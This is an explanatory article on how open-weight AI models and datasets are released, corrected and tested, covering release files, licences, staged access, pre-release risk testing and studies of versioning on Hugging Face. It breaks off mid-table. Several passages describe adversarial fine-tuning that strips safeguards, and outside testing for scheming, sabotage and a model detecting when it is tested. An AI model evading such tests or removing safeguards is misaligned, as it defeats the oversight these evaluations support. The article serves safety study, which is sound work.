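# How open-weight models and datasets are released, fixed and scrutinised

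## What an open release contains

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence model whose weights anyone can download. Weights are the numbers that a developer sets by training a model on large amounts of text, code or images, and they determine what the model outputs for a given input. Anyone with the weights can run the model on their own hardware, study it, train it further and pass it on. For many well-known AI products, including Anthropic's Claude, the company keeps the weights on its own servers, and customers send requests to those servers.

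Meta's Llama family, DeepSeek's R1 and Alibaba's Qwen models are open-weight, and in August 2025 OpenAI published two such models, its first since GPT-2 in 2019. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the best open-weight models less than a year behind the best closed ones. Organisations also publish datasets, which are collections of examples used to train or test models. Users and researchers keep finding faults in both models and datasets after publication. A publisher's options for dealing with a fault depend on which part of the release contains it and who already has a copy.

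### The files of one release

On 25 August 2026 the Chinese developer Z.ai published GLM-5.3, a text model meant mainly for programming and other long tasks. Its files are on Hugging Face, a widely used site for sharing models, in a repository, which is an online folder with a recorded history of changes. The site's counter has since passed 440,000 downloads.

The weights make up almost the whole of Z.ai's *GLM-5.3* repository (2026). It holds 753 billion of them in 141 files, and nearly every weight takes up one byte, so a full download is about 756 gigabytes. An index records which file holds each block of weights. Z.ai stored them as "safetensors", a format that Hugging Face's *Model(s) Release Checklist* recommends as safer and faster than the older "pickle" format. If a file is missing or damaged, the user notices at once because the model fails to load or produces nonsense. A fault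 from training is much harder to notice, because the files load properly and the model goes wrong only on certain kinds of request.

Two short configuration files come with the weights. The main one specifies the type of network, how many of its specialised sub-networks work on each piece of text (eight, for GLM-5.3), and which layers keep their numbers at higher precision. If an entry is wrong, the loading program may build a network that does not fit the weights, or misread the numbers. The other file holds default settings for writing text. In a copy of the earlier GLM-5 that the user ASI233 posted, this file lists three codes that mark the end of an answer and a "temperature" of 1.0, which controls how much chance affects the choice of each next word. If an end code is missing, the model may keep writing after its answer is complete.

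The tokenizer turns text into numbered units, called tokens, and turns the model's output back into text. During training, the model learned to associate each number with one fragment of text, so a tokenizer with the wrong numbering scrambles the input, often without an error message.

Chat applications store a conversation as a list of messages, but the model takes in one continuous text. The chat template is the program that converts the list into that text, using the same format as the training material. It marks each speaker and describes any tools the model may use. The GLM-5.3 template runs to more than 250 lines. It puts the results of tool calls in the same order as the calls and replaces images with a reminder that the model cannot process them. It also writes the reasoning effort level at the top of the text, using the highest level if the application passes an unrecognised value.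 Users see none of this. A faulty template can make a good model look poor, because the model receives text in a format it was not trained on.

A model card describes a model's uses, tests and limits. In the *GLM-5.3* model card (2026), Z.ai compares the model with seven others on 16 tests and gives the settings for most of them in footnotes. Users need some of these details to run the model well. To reproduce the scores, they have to leave reasoning effort at its maximum. For chat applications, Z.ai advises turning on a setting that drops the model's reasoning from earlier turns. A mistake in the card can lead readers to run the model wrongly or trust it with the wrong task.

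The last part of the release is the licence. Z.ai's text follows the short, permissive MIT software licence almost word for word, according to *GLM-5.3*, an analysis of the release by the Italian technology company noze. Z.ai adds one condition. A business that sells access to the model, and whose group takes in more than $10 billion over any twelve months, must pass a security review by Z.ai before any commercial use.

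Some releases have no licence at all. In *The Model Openness Framework*, White, Osborne and colleagues (2024) cited a count in which about 65% of the models and 72% of the datasets on Hugging Face had none, so users had no clear permission to publish even a repaired copy. They also argued that weights are data, and that software licences such as MIT do not properly cover them. The Linux Foundation (2026) has since released OpenMDW-1.1, a licence that covers every part of a model release, and NVIDIA plans to use it for several of its model families.

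### Open-weight and open-source

The GLM-5.3 repository contains neither the training data nor the training code, though journalists and companies often describe models like it as "open source". Bengio and colleagues note that the same is true of most public releases. The Open Source AI Definition, which the Open Source Initiative adopted in October 2024, requires a developer to publish the weights, the complete code for training and running the system, and enough information about the data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. The developer must release all of this on terms that let anyone use, study, modify and share the system. White and colleagues instead sort releases into three classes according to which of 17 components the developer has published under open licences, from the final weights and basic documents in the lowest class to the training datasets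 and intermediate checkpoints (sets of weights saved during training) in the highest.

GLM-5.3 does not meet the definition or qualify for even the lowest class, because the clause on large businesses restricts use. The BigScience research project published the data and code for its BLOOM model as well as the weights, but White and colleagues do not count it as open either, because its licence restricts use.

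Neither scheme has settled how people use the words. OpenUK's *AI Openness Report July 2026* concluded that the Open Source AI Definition "did not gain support" and that measuring openness component by component was probably better. In June 2026 the G7 digital ministers also rejected a simple division into open and closed, according to TechTarget's *A legal minefield*.

For someone looking for faults, which components are released matters more than whether the release is called open. An outsider who has only the weights can show that a model misbehaves and try to change it by further training. If the data and training code are also released, they can search for the examples that caused the behaviour, remove them and retrain the model, if they can pay for the computing.

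### From the developer to the end user

Four other parties may stand between the developer and the person who reads the model's answer. A hosting platform, in this case Hugging Face, stores the files and can take a repository down. Makers of derived models download the weights and alter them. Some fine-tune the model, training it further on a smaller set of examples. Others quantise it, storing each weight with fewer bits so that the model needs less memory. By September 2026 the GLM-5.3 page listed three fine-tuned and 37 quantised versions. A hosting company runs the model on its own servers and sells access to it. An application builder puts the model, or a hosting company's service, into a product, and the end user may not know which model it uses.

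Each of these parties can introduce a fault or change how the model behaves. Featherless AI's paid service, *GLM-5.3* (2026), lets the model take in about 32,000 tokens at a time, whereas Z.ai ran some of its own tests with a limit of a million. The user luchangli03 noticed that the configuration file in a compressed version of GLM-5.2 differed from the official one. The compressed version's maker explained that the export software had rewritten some fields, and then corrected them by hand. Licences also change along the way. Le Hors (2026), in *MOT*, counts "illegally converted licenses" among the common problems of open AI.

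A user who sees a bad answer therefore cannot tell from the answer alone whether the weights, the template, the compression or the hosting company's settings produced it. Responsibility is also hard to assign. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), by the safety organisation Concordia AI and Z.ai, treats as an open question who is responsible for a model that someone has modified for harmful purposes after its release.

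### Why a publisher cannot recall a release

The operator of a closed model can correct it by replacing the weights or the surrounding software on its own servers. Every customer's requests then go to the corrected version, whether or not the customer knows about the fault.

The publisher of an open-weight model can correct a released file only by uploading a new one to the repository and asking people to download it. Z.ai did this within days of releasing GLM-5.3-Flash, the smaller counterpart to GLM-5.3. In a notice on the *GLM-5.3-Flash* page (2026), it asked everyone who had downloaded the model before 00:30 Beijing time on 27 August to download the chat template again. Someone who copied the files on 26 August and never checked the page again would still be using the old template.

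Taking the repository down would not solve the problem. Bengio and colleagues observe that removing a model from a platform deters many casual users, but determined ones can still find copies that others have stored or uploaded elsewhere. One such copy is ASI233's duplicate of GLM-5, which is in an account that Z.ai does not control. The publisher also cannot see who is running an old version, so it cannot warn them individually. Tse and colleagues describe release as "one-directional", meaning that a company can open a closed model at any time but cannot close an open one.

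The same arrangement protects users from unwanted changes. A hospital that has tested one version of a model can keep using it for years. It can also pin that version, which means setting its software to load the files as they stood at one recorded change (a commit) instead of the newest ones. Customers of a closed model can use an old version only as long as the operator offers it.

### Weights compared with source code

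Developers cannot recall ordinary open-source software either. Old copies stay on other people's machines until someone updates them, and many people never do. Open-weight models and datasets differ from software in what a correction looks like and how far its recipients can check it.

Programmers write source code as explicit instructions, which a compiler turns directly into a program. Training derives a model's weights from patterns in data, and All Things Open drew this contrast when it argued that datasets are a poor equivalent of source code. A programmer can usually trace a fault in ordinary software to particular lines, and the patch may change only a few of them. Anyone who maintains a copy can read the patch, judge it and apply it while keeping their own changes to the rest.

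Nobody can do the same with 753 billion weights. A single behaviour generally depends on a great many weights, each of which also affects many other behaviours. Researchers can link some behaviours to particular parts of a network, but they have no general method for working out from the weights alone what a change will do. To correct a behaviour, a developer usually trains the model further, which slightly changes a large share of the weights, and then publishes a complete new set. Z.ai built GLM-5.3 from the same base model as GLM-5.2 and got every improvement from further training, but users still had to download all 141 files. A recipient can compare the old and new weights to see which ones changed, but has to run and test the model to learn how its behaviour changed. Those tests cover only the behaviours that someone thought to check.

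The smaller files in a release behave much more like software than the weights do, because users can read what changed in them. Even an important change to the weights is not readable in this way. One user read a recorded change to the GLM-5.3-Flash template, saw that it removed support for images, and asked whether Z.ai would release the model's image abilities later. The user was told that the change was a mistake and that the current version supported images again.

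### Four kinds of correction

Fixing a fault in the configuration, tokenizer or chat template requires changing only the small files that accompany the weights, and people can read those changes line by line. Anyone with an old copy needs to download only the corrected file, though a hosting company may also have to restart its service, and makers of derived models have to copy the change into their own repositories.

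If the fault is in what the model has learned, the publisher has to correct the weights, which takes further training and new tests. Everyone who wants the corrected model then has to replace most of what they downloaded, and anyone who built a derived model on the old weights has to decide whether to rebuild it.

Corrections to a published dataset remove, relabel or replace examples. They help people who later train or test models on the dataset. But a model already trained on the faulty examples does not change until its developer retrains it, and scores from a faulty test set stay wrong until someone reruns the test.

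The publisher needs to correct the documentation when a score, a recommended setting, a stated limit or the licence text is wrong, or when someone finds a fault that the publisher cannot yet repair. Such a correction does not change the model, but people who must keep using an old copy can learn from it which tasks not to use the model for. On Hugging Face, the publisher can also add a line to an older model's card so that its page shows a banner linking to the newer version.

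## Testing and staged access before the weights are published

A publisher cannot take weights back, so it has to look for dangerous abilities before uploading them. Some developers of capable open-weight models now do this by testing the models, sometimes in versions they have deliberately made more dangerous, and by letting selected outsiders use them while access can still be withdrawn.

Neither method gives certainty. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told a Canadian parliamentary hearing that current tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but not that it is safe. The publisher of an open-weight model still has to decide whether to release the weights based on the evidence available at the time.

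### The Concordia AI and Z.ai framework

Concordia AI and Z.ai's framework sets out a procedure for this decision. It covers only open-weight models whose abilities in dangerous fields approach or match those of the best models of any kind. Tse and colleagues adapted it from an earlier framework by Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI, which defines "red lines" (unacceptable outcomes) and "yellow lines" (early warning signs) for fields such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. Many of the earlier framework's precautions depend on the developer being able to monitor use and withdraw access. Tse and colleagues consider four dimensions to work out how much more cautious an open release has to be.

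- **Deployment environment** is the setting in which people use the model. A downloaded model can end up in a hospital, a bank or a hobbyist's computer, under any country's laws, and the developer cannot enforce the same rules in all of them. A lower level of ability should therefore trigger scrutiny.
- **Threat source** is whoever or whatever could cause the harm, including human error and flaws in the model itself. Tse and colleagues sort the people involved into four groups: ordinary users who rely on ready-made tools, skilled developers with a single machine, professional teams, and actors with resources comparable to the developer's. An open release reaches all of them at once. A professional team can also strip out the safeguards and post the altered model for ordinary users.
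- **Enabling capability** is what the model can do that makes a particular harm possible. The developer should measure the most that a well-resourced actor could get out of the weights by training them further, which may be much more than the published model will do.
- **Societal resilience** is a society's capacity to withstand and recover from harm. It depends on such things as software defences and whether companies that sell synthetic DNA check their orders. Open weights can increase it, because defenders can run and adapt the model themselves.

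A model crosses the threshold when the environment, the threats and the capability together exceed what society can absorb. There is no formula for this, and Tse and colleagues call for a "holistic judgment". The same model could be too risky to publish this year and acceptable later, once defences have improved. Two careful reviewers could disagree, and an outsider would have no calculation to check.

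The judgement places the model in one of three zones.

| Zone | Judgement | Release decision |
|---|---|---|
| Green | The risk is broadly acceptable, even if someone removes the safeguards or retrains the model to do harm | Publish the weights with documentation, and follow their effects through whatever feedback is available |
| Yellow | The risk is tolerable only if the developer and the hosting platforms take extra precautions | Restrict or stage access, for example by admitting vetted researchers and auditors, or by offering the model only as a hosted service while evaluating a release of the weights |
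| Red | The model crosses a red line | Suspend or postpone the release and evaluate the model again |

A developer cannot place a model in the green zone just because it refuses harmful requests. According to the UK AI Security Institute, other people can undo current safeguards of this kind in minutes with a few dozen training examples. If a published model turns out to belong in the red zone, the developer can no longer withhold it, and everyone else has to limit the damage.

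How much testing a model needs depends on how it compares with the best closed models. A model that exceeds them calls for the most intensive tests and an outside audit, whereas one well below them needs only a simplified evaluation. Tse and colleagues also want developers to repeat the relevant tests after any material change to one of the following:

- the training data
- the training that follows the initial stage (post-training)
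- the model's architecture
- its ability to use tools or act as an agent
- the way the developer releases it

GLM-5.3 shows why post-training is on the list. Post-training alone raised the score on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks, from GLM-5.2's 24.4 to 54.4. The last item on the list means that a developer should test again when it moves a model from a hosted service to a public download, even if the weights have not changed. Tse and colleagues also advise developers to review their thresholds periodically, because small increases in risk from one release to the next can add up.

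Most of the framework is recommendation, and Tse and colleagues do not report that any developer has sorted a model into one of the zones. Their one worked example of a staged release is GLM-5.3, which Z.ai had published before the framework appeared. Z.ai employees helped write the paper, so the example is also the company's account of its own conduct. Developers already take some of the individual steps. OpenAI and Thinking Machines have each tested altered versions of a model before release, Thinking Machines has also brought in outside testers, and Z.ai has given selected partners early access.

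### Testing what others could make of the model

Developers of open-weight models have usually estimated harm by checking how often the model refuses unsafe requests. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) object that these results describe only the released version. Before the company published its gpt-oss models in August 2025, they tried to estimate how harmful a capable attacker could make the larger one.

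They imagined an attacker with technical expertise, the ability to collect specialist data and millions of dollars for computing, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch. Stating these assumptions helps. Zhang found that developers often leave such assumptions unstated or vague, which makes their results hard to compare, and proposed describing every imagined attacker by six attributes, including expertise, money and time.

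OpenAI then trained the model further to make it as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, and kept the resulting versions private. It compared them with three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and with its own closed model o3, which it had already judged to be below its "High" level of risk. In biology, a model reaches that level if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

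The extra training raised many of the biology scores substantially, but the altered model still did worse than o3 on all but one of OpenAI's biology tests. In tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit, it did about as well as o3 on average. It generally did better than the open-weight models, though often by small margins. Another open-weight model already scored at or near the level of the version OpenAI published on most of the tests.

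In cybersecurity, the extra training made little difference, and the model still performed worse than o3. No model completed any of the exercises on simulated computer networks without hints. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as poor time management and trouble with tools, which more security training did not fix.

Wallace and colleagues concluded that publishing gpt-oss might add a little to the biological capabilities already available but would not substantially advance them, and this contributed to OpenAI's decision to release it. They did not give the rival models the same extra training, so they underestimated what an attacker could do with them, which probably made gpt-oss look relatively more dangerous than it was. They may also have underestimated gpt-oss, since their training data was limited and a real attacker might build better tools around the model.

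OpenAI had also tried to reduce the risk during training by filtering out some hazardous material and roughly halving several biology datasets. A comparison with o4-mini, a closed model trained without that halving, showed no clear effect on biology scores.

The study relies heavily on marginal risk, the risk that a release adds beyond what existing models allow. Wallace and colleagues warn against relying on it alone, because a series of releases may gradually reach a dangerous level of risk even if each adds little to the one before. They want developers to consider absolute risk too.

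Thinking Machines, the American company led by the former OpenAI executive Mira Murati, used a similar approach in July 2026. On 15 July it published Inkling, a model with 975 billion weights that takes in text, images and audio, but held back Inkling-Small, which has 276 billion. Willison (2026) noted in *Inkling* that the company was still testing the smaller model and had promised to release the weights "once that work is complete". It released them on 30 July, according to its *Inkling-Small Model Card* (2026).

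The company described its tests in Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, which it published the next day. Its own staff tested both models for dangerous knowledge and for willingness to help with misuse, including prompts in 17 languages that combined harmful requests with harmless look-alikes. Four outside organisations had early access to Inkling:

- Scale AI looked for violations of the company's rules on model behaviour.
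- Handshake AI tested conversations with vulnerable users, for instance about suicide and eating disorders.
- FAR.AI tested for help with cyberattacks and with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.
- Apollo Research looked for scheming, sabotage and signs that the model could tell when someone was testing it.

Thinking Machines also trained versions of both models to comply with harmful requests and ran the weapons and cyberattack tests on them. It found that these versions offered no help beyond what existing open-weight models provide, and concluded that releasing Inkling was unlikely to add material risk. The post contains no scores to support this. The conclusion also rests on comparison with models that anyone can already download, so Wallace and colleagues' warning about a series of small steps applies to it.

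### Opening access in stages

In a staged release, the developer gives access to successively larger groups before it publishes the weights. For example, OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2 in 2019 because it feared misuse, according to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model*, and published it later that year.

For future models, Thinking Machines describes several stages that a developer can use before an open release. Selected defenders first query the model on the company's servers to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems. Vetted defenders may then fine-tune it there to build protective tools, and vetted safety researchers may examine its internal workings. The public gets a monitored service before anyone can download the weights. While the weights stay on its servers, the company can monitor use and cut off people who abuse the model.

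Thinking Machines wants each expansion of access to depend on evidence about both the model and society's defences, and a model may never reach the last stage. But the company has not yet decided what evidence would justify or stop the next step, so for now the policy commits it to little. It also has a commercial interest in the middle stage, fine-tuning on a provider's servers, because its product Tinker offers that service. Inkling was not released to the public in stages. Apart from early testers, customers got access through Tinker at the same time as the public got the weights.

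*Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on open-weight governance, similarly recommends tying the openness of a release to demonstrated safety and the circumstances, rather than to a general belief for or against open models.

Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in stages in August 2026. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that on 14 August the company announced the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that it would delay the weights by two weeks to test further and strengthen safeguards. Subscribers could already use the model through Z.ai's own service. The company reserved the most sensitive attack-related features for vetted security partners, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026). It published the weights on 25 August, eleven days after the announcement.

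Gabriel Wagner, a researcher at Concordia AI, told Reuters that as far as he knew no Chinese laboratory had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds before. Concordia AI is Z.ai's partner on the framework.

The danger that prompted the delay was partly a side effect of training. Z.ai rewarded the model for finding security flaws, but the model's ability to exploit them grew more than the company intended, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article on the education company DeepLearning.AI's website. On CyberGym, which tests whether a model can find known flaws, GLM-5.3 got the highest score in Z.ai's comparison, 84.5%. On ExploitBench, it scored well below the best closed model's 78.0.

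OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned that open-weight models with such skills would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". The DeepLearning.AI article contrasts this warning with a joint American and British government evaluation of Kimi K3, another open-weight model. Kimi K3 achieved the most severe type of attack on none of ExploitBench's 41 tasks, while the strongest closed models averaged 20 such attacks with their safeguards off. This is only weak reassurance about GLM-5.3, because it scored 54.4 on ExploitBench in Z.ai's tests, compared with 32.2 for Kimi K3.

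A trial on hosted servers can also miss ordinary faults in the files that other people will download and run with their own software. Users of OpenRouter and other services tried GLM-5.3-Flash under the name "Ox Alpha" before Z.ai revealed what it was, but Z.ai still had to correct the model's chat template afterwards.

### What a gated download can enforce

A gated download is more open than a hosted service but less open than a fully public release. Anyone can see the repository on the hosting platform, but to download the weights they must log in, give some details about themselves and accept the publisher's terms. The publisher can approve requests automatically or review each one.

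Requiring people to identify themselves and apply before they download a model keeps out those who are unwilling to do so, and lets the publisher refuse an applicant or stop approving new ones. The publisher also gets a list of people who downloaded the model and can write to them if it later finds a fault.

Once an approved person has downloaded the weights, gating cannot stop them from altering the model or passing it on. In early 2023 Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model only to researchers who applied for them, and within about a week someone had posted them online for anyone to download. The terms of use are a legal promise that no technical measure enforces, and Tse and colleagues note that they are often missing from derived models uploaded to the same platforms. Gating can slow a model's spread and leave a record of its first recipients, but if the model would be dangerous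 in the wrong hands, one untrustworthy recipient is enough to defeat the purpose of gating.

### How much testing to require

Few developers could afford to repeat OpenAI's study for every model. Casper and colleagues note in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) that testing altered models can take a lot of computing, because someone has to train the altered versions first. They see a need for shared infrastructure that can evaluate thousands of models. Requiring the most expensive tests for every model would burden many small developers whose models pose little danger.

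*The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026) proposes weighing what a test would reveal against the burden it imposes. A developer can start with a simple test, such as multiple-choice questions on a dangerous subject. If the model does badly, that may be enough to rule out an elevated risk, and the developer can skip more demanding tests. When nobody has estimated a model's risk yet, the developer can take any plans to make it openly available into account when choosing a test.

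Proportionality can also be a reason to test open-weight models more than developers do now. Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) argue in *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* that existing practices, which developers mostly designed for closed models, do not account for the distinct risks of open weights. They proposed four approaches and checked 37 families of open-weight models released between January 2025 and April 2026 against them. Only one family met all four, and most met none.

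That count suggests that studies like OpenAI's are rare, though it measures developers against the researchers' own standard. It does not show that the other 36 families are dangerous, and some may be so weak that a few cheap tests would have been enough. Inkling and GLM-5.3 came out too late to be included.

### Objections to chosen partners

Staged access delays outside scrutiny, which is one of the main benefits of publishing weights. According to Tse and colleagues, researchers who have the weights can check the developer's claims, look for bugs and biases, and try out attacks with the same tools that real attackers would use. Most researchers can't do this until the weights are published.

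Until the weights are published, the developer decides who can examine the model more closely. It may leave out critical researchers, while partner companies get a head start in protecting their own systems and perhaps in selling protection to others. Z.ai offered to have a GLM model scan the code of open-source projects for bugs, which could help maintainers who were not among its partners, but it controlled that service too.

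The public waited only eleven days for the weights of GLM-5.3, so little scrutiny was lost. The short wait also limited what the partners could achieve, since organisations often need more than eleven days to fix their software after learning of a flaw. A delay of several months would give defenders more time, but it would make the objection about lost scrutiny much stronger. Thinking Machines acknowledges part of this difficulty, writing that the stages have to move quickly enough for defenders' lessons to stay relevant.

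A developer can answer much of the objection without giving up early testing. It can name its testers, explain how it chose them, let them publish their findings and put the results in the model card, though recent cards contain little of this.

### Thin model cards

In the *GLM-5.3* card, Z.ai acknowledges that the model's cyber abilities "developed faster than we expected" and gives its scores on three security tests. The card does not include results from the safety evaluation for which Z.ai delayed the weights, identify the security partners, or say whether their work led to any changes. The technical report that Z.ai asks researchers to cite is about GLM-5, an earlier model.

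Willison found Inkling's model card "much shorter" than those he had come to expect from American AI companies. He saw almost nothing of interest in the accompanying document on training data, which attributes the data to the open internet, public repositories and unnamed third parties. The safety section in Thinking Machines' *Inkling-NVFP4*, the page for a compressed version of the model, lists the topics tested, including flattery, manipulation and emotional dependency. The company named the outside testers in a policy post two weeks after Inkling's release.

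OpenAI's gpt-oss study is much more useful to an outsider because it gives the scores, names the comparison models and lists its own weaknesses. Tse and colleagues recommend that model cards also disclose whether a model reasons at length before it answers, whether anyone monitors that reasoning or only the final answer, and what risk remains. Z.ai's card for GLM-5.3 doesn't cover monitoring or remaining risk.

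## Version names, revisions and change records

A model card or a safety test describes one set of files. Someone who reads that a model passed a test, or that its publisher fixed a fault, needs to know whether their copy is the one the publisher tested or fixed, and often cannot tell from the model's name.

A publisher can release a changed model in a new repository under a new name, as Z.ai did when it followed GLM-5.2 with GLM-5.3. Users then keep the old model until they choose to switch. The publisher can also upload new files to the existing repository and keep the name, as Z.ai did with the chat template of GLM-5.3-Flash, in which case users may receive the new files without asking for them.

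### Loading the latest files or a pinned commit

Hugging Face repositories use Git, a program software developers use to record changes to source code. For each commit, Git computes a 40-character code from the files and their history. Any change to a file produces a different code, so each code identifies one exact state of the repository. The code does not prove who made the files; that requires a digital signature.

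Castaño, Cabañas and colleagues (2024), in *How do Machine Learning Models Change?*, list a commit to Falcon-40B, a text model from the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi. Its title is "Move to in-library checkpoint (for real this time)", and it added entries to the main configuration file, including the number of layers in the network. A program can load Falcon-40B with either of these lines:

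```
from_pretrained("tiiuae/falcon-40b")

from_pretrained("tiiuae/falcon-40b",
    revision="4a70170c215b36a3cce4b4253f6d0612bb7d4146")
```

The first line loads the newest files, whatever they are that day. The second pins the model to its state just after that commit.

Suppose one team used the first line the day before the commit and another used it the day after. Both would write "Falcon-40B" in their reports but would be running different files. If the first team later moved to a new server with no stored copy, it would download the newer files without anyone deciding to update. With the second line, both teams would load the same files on any date.

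A publisher can also attach a readable label such as "v1.0", called a tag, to a commit. Tags are easier to use than 40-character codes, although a publisher can move a tag to a different commit. Few publishers use them. Castaño and colleagues found tagged releases for only about 550 of roughly 380,000 models, and some of those tags marked steps in training rather than finished versions.

A user who pins a version receives no corrections until someone changes the pin. Pinning also works only while the repository exists. In *Towards Semantic Versioning of Open Pre-trained Language Model Releases on Hugging Face*, Ajibode, Bangash and colleagues (2024) studied 52,227 language models and found that 95 of the repositories had become unreachable before the study was finished, perhaps because their owners had deleted or renamed them. Anyone who depends on a pinned model therefore also needs their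 own copy.

### A separate repository for each set of weights

Hugging Face advises publishers to give each variant of a model its own repository. Each variant then has its own web address and download count, and is easier to find by searching. The publisher can group the repositories into a collection, as Alibaba's Qwen team did for Qwen3-VL. Quantised copies should also go in a separate repository, with a link to the original model and a note on how their performance differs.

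If a publisher follows this advice and never changes the files after release, the model's name identifies them almost as well as a pinned revision. But the model's history is then split between repositories. The commits for version 2 don't include those for version 1, and the publisher may not have said how the two versions are related.

The banner that links an older model's page to its successor partly fixes this. The publisher turns it on with a "new_version" line, which doesn't describe what changed. The line has to point to a different repository, so it can't be used to announce new files under an old name. A program that loads the old model automatically will keep loading it, and its owner may never visit the page. People who do see the banner may not switch to the new version.

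Ajibode and colleagues tried to trace such histories by hand. They searched owners' accounts for earlier or later versions of 330 models with whole version numbers, such as v2, and 288 with decimal ones, such as v1.2. They found none for 57% of the models with whole numbers and 65% of those with decimals. They suspect that owners deleted some of the missing versions. Other owners may have published only one version, since a public v2 can follow a v1 that stayed on someone's own computer.

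### How publishers name their models

Ajibode and colleagues started with 196,211 language models on Hugging Face on 17 March 2024. They dropped those whose base model they could not identify and a few whose size they could not determine, which left 52,227. Most of these are derived models, and many come from individuals rather than large developers. The sample also excludes 1,497 models that required an access request.

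Researchers sampled 384 model names, each from a different owner, and divided them into parts. "TinyLlama-1.1B-usk-v1", for example, contains a base model, a size, an identifier that the owner made up, and a version. They found 12 kinds of part, which owners had combined in 148 ways. The most common pattern, an identifier alone, accounted for only 18% of the names. About 40% included the base model and 34% the size, but only about 5% included a version.

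A computer search of all 52,227 names found a version number in 3,471 of them, or 6.64%. The search looked only for numbers after the letter "v", so it missed names such as "vicuna-7b-1.1" and would also have missed "GLM-5.3". The true share is therefore higher, but these figures don't show by how much.

A derived model's name also gives little information about where the model came from. Ajibode and colleagues traced all 52,227 models to 299 base models, and the 15 most popular, led by Llama, BERT and Mistral, accounted for almost 86% of the total. They took most of this information from the configuration file's field for the network family, such as "llama". The field does not distinguish one Llama release from another, so a user cannot tell from it whether a derived model inherited a fault that Meta has since corrected. For about 71% of the models, they could not tell from the name, configuration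 or tags whether the maker had fine-tuned, quantised or otherwise altered the base model.

### Weight changes without a version number

Ajibode and colleagues recorded 1,282,874 changes to files of every kind, of which 524,419, or 40.88%, affected weight files. In their abstract, they give this share as 40.87% and misdescribe it as the percentage of weight-file changes that version names and documentation fail to reflect.

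The paper later subtracts 0.66% from this figure and concludes that about 40.21% of changes were "implicit". But the 0.66% is the number of models with a version in their name (3,471) divided by the number of changes to weight files (524,419). The two percentages have different bases, so subtracting one from the other is meaningless.

Counting each version number as one announced change would class more than 99% of the changes to weight files as unannounced, which would greatly overstate the number of silent updates. One new version of a large model can replace more than a hundred weight files, and some changes only store the same weights in another format. *Analyzing the Evolution and Maintenance of ML Models on Hugging Face* (Castaño, Franch and colleagues, 2023) also describes training programs that upload the weights automatically after every step, which produces long series of commits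 that nobody meant as versions. A publisher may also explain a change in a commit message or on the model card without putting a number in the name.

Publishers changed weight files more often than any other type of file, and very few models had a version number of the kind the researchers searched for. A user who knows only a model's name usually cannot tell whether its weights have changed. Nobody has established how many of the 524,419 changes made a model behave differently.

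### What major and minor versions contain

Software developers often use semantic versioning, in which a version has three numbers, such as 2.4.1. They raise the first (major) number when an update may break programs that depend on the software. They raise the second (minor) number for compatible new features and the third (patch) number for compatible bug fixes. Someone who sees 2.4.1 become 2.4.2 can usually install the update without changing their own code.

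Hugging Face has no such rule for models, but some owners use similar-looking numbers. Ajibode and colleagues called whole numbers such as v2 "major" and decimals such as v1.2 "minor", and compared the pairs of versions they could find. The base model had changed in 13% of the major pairs and in none of the minor ones. Weight files differed in 67% of the major pairs and 48% of the minor ones. Both differences were statistically significant.

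These figures probably miss many new sets of weights because, to save computing time, the researchers compared the sizes of the weight files in each pair instead of their contents. Further training changes the values of the weights but normally not their number or the space each one takes up, so a completely retrained model can have files of exactly the same size. Castaño and colleagues' 2024 study, the only close look at the question, examined 173 tagged releases of 27 models and found that most changes between releases altered the values of the weights but not the structure.

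Ajibode and colleagues then read the documentation for 71 major and 40 minor pairs whose weight files differed in size. They sorted the changes they found into nine categories. Six showed no significant difference between major and minor versions:

- model architecture
- performance
- training data
- training software
- energy use
- the measures used to evaluate the model

Changes to the configuration, the licence and a mixed group of other items did differ significantly, but the abstract omits these exceptions. It reports no significant difference in the types of change and suggests that owners often choose version numbers arbitrarily.

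That goes further than the evidence supports. Forty minor pairs are too few to rule out real differences, and the results for base models and weight files show that a major number does make a large change more likely. But users cannot tell from the number alone what changed, and sometimes they cannot tell from the documentation either. Between versions 0.2 and 0.3 of Superswallow-70b, for example, the weight files changed, but the only difference in the accompanying text was the model's name.

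### What commit histories record

If version names are unreliable, a user can read the list of commits. In a 2023 study, Castaño and colleagues collected about 2.76 million commits from more than 380,000 models and used a small language model to classify the messages. It labelled 89.3% as "perfective" (general improvements and routine updates), 6.1% as "adaptive" (additions such as a new file format) and only 2.46% as purely "corrective".

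The last figure, 2.46%, is closer to the share of commits that publishers openly described as fixes than to the share that repaired faults, because the classification relied on what people wrote. A commit with the message "Fix Typo" counted as corrective, whereas "Update tokenizer.json" counted as perfective, even though updating a tokenizer may repair a fault that had scrambled the model's input. The figure therefore does not show that faults are rare or that publishers seldom repair them.

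Half of the models had three commits or fewer. The median time between commits was 27 minutes, but the mean was 52.6 days, so much of the activity happens in short bursts separated by long gaps. Castaño and colleagues also used a statistical method to divide the models into two groups, and placed 16.4% in the "high maintenance" one. These had 28.7 commits on average, compared with 3.0 in the other group. The division depends on measures of activity, such as the number of commits and contributors and the share of discussions that someone had closed, so the 16.4% is not the share of models that are well looked after. A sound model that needs no repairs would land in the low group, and a poor one with frequent automatic uploads could land in the high group.

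The 2024 study by Castaño and colleagues used finer categories. They drew a random sample of 50,000 models and had Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash classify 235,128 commits. They had refined its instructions until its answers closely matched their own on samples of 35. The three commonest types were:

| Type of change | Commits | Share |
|---|---|---|
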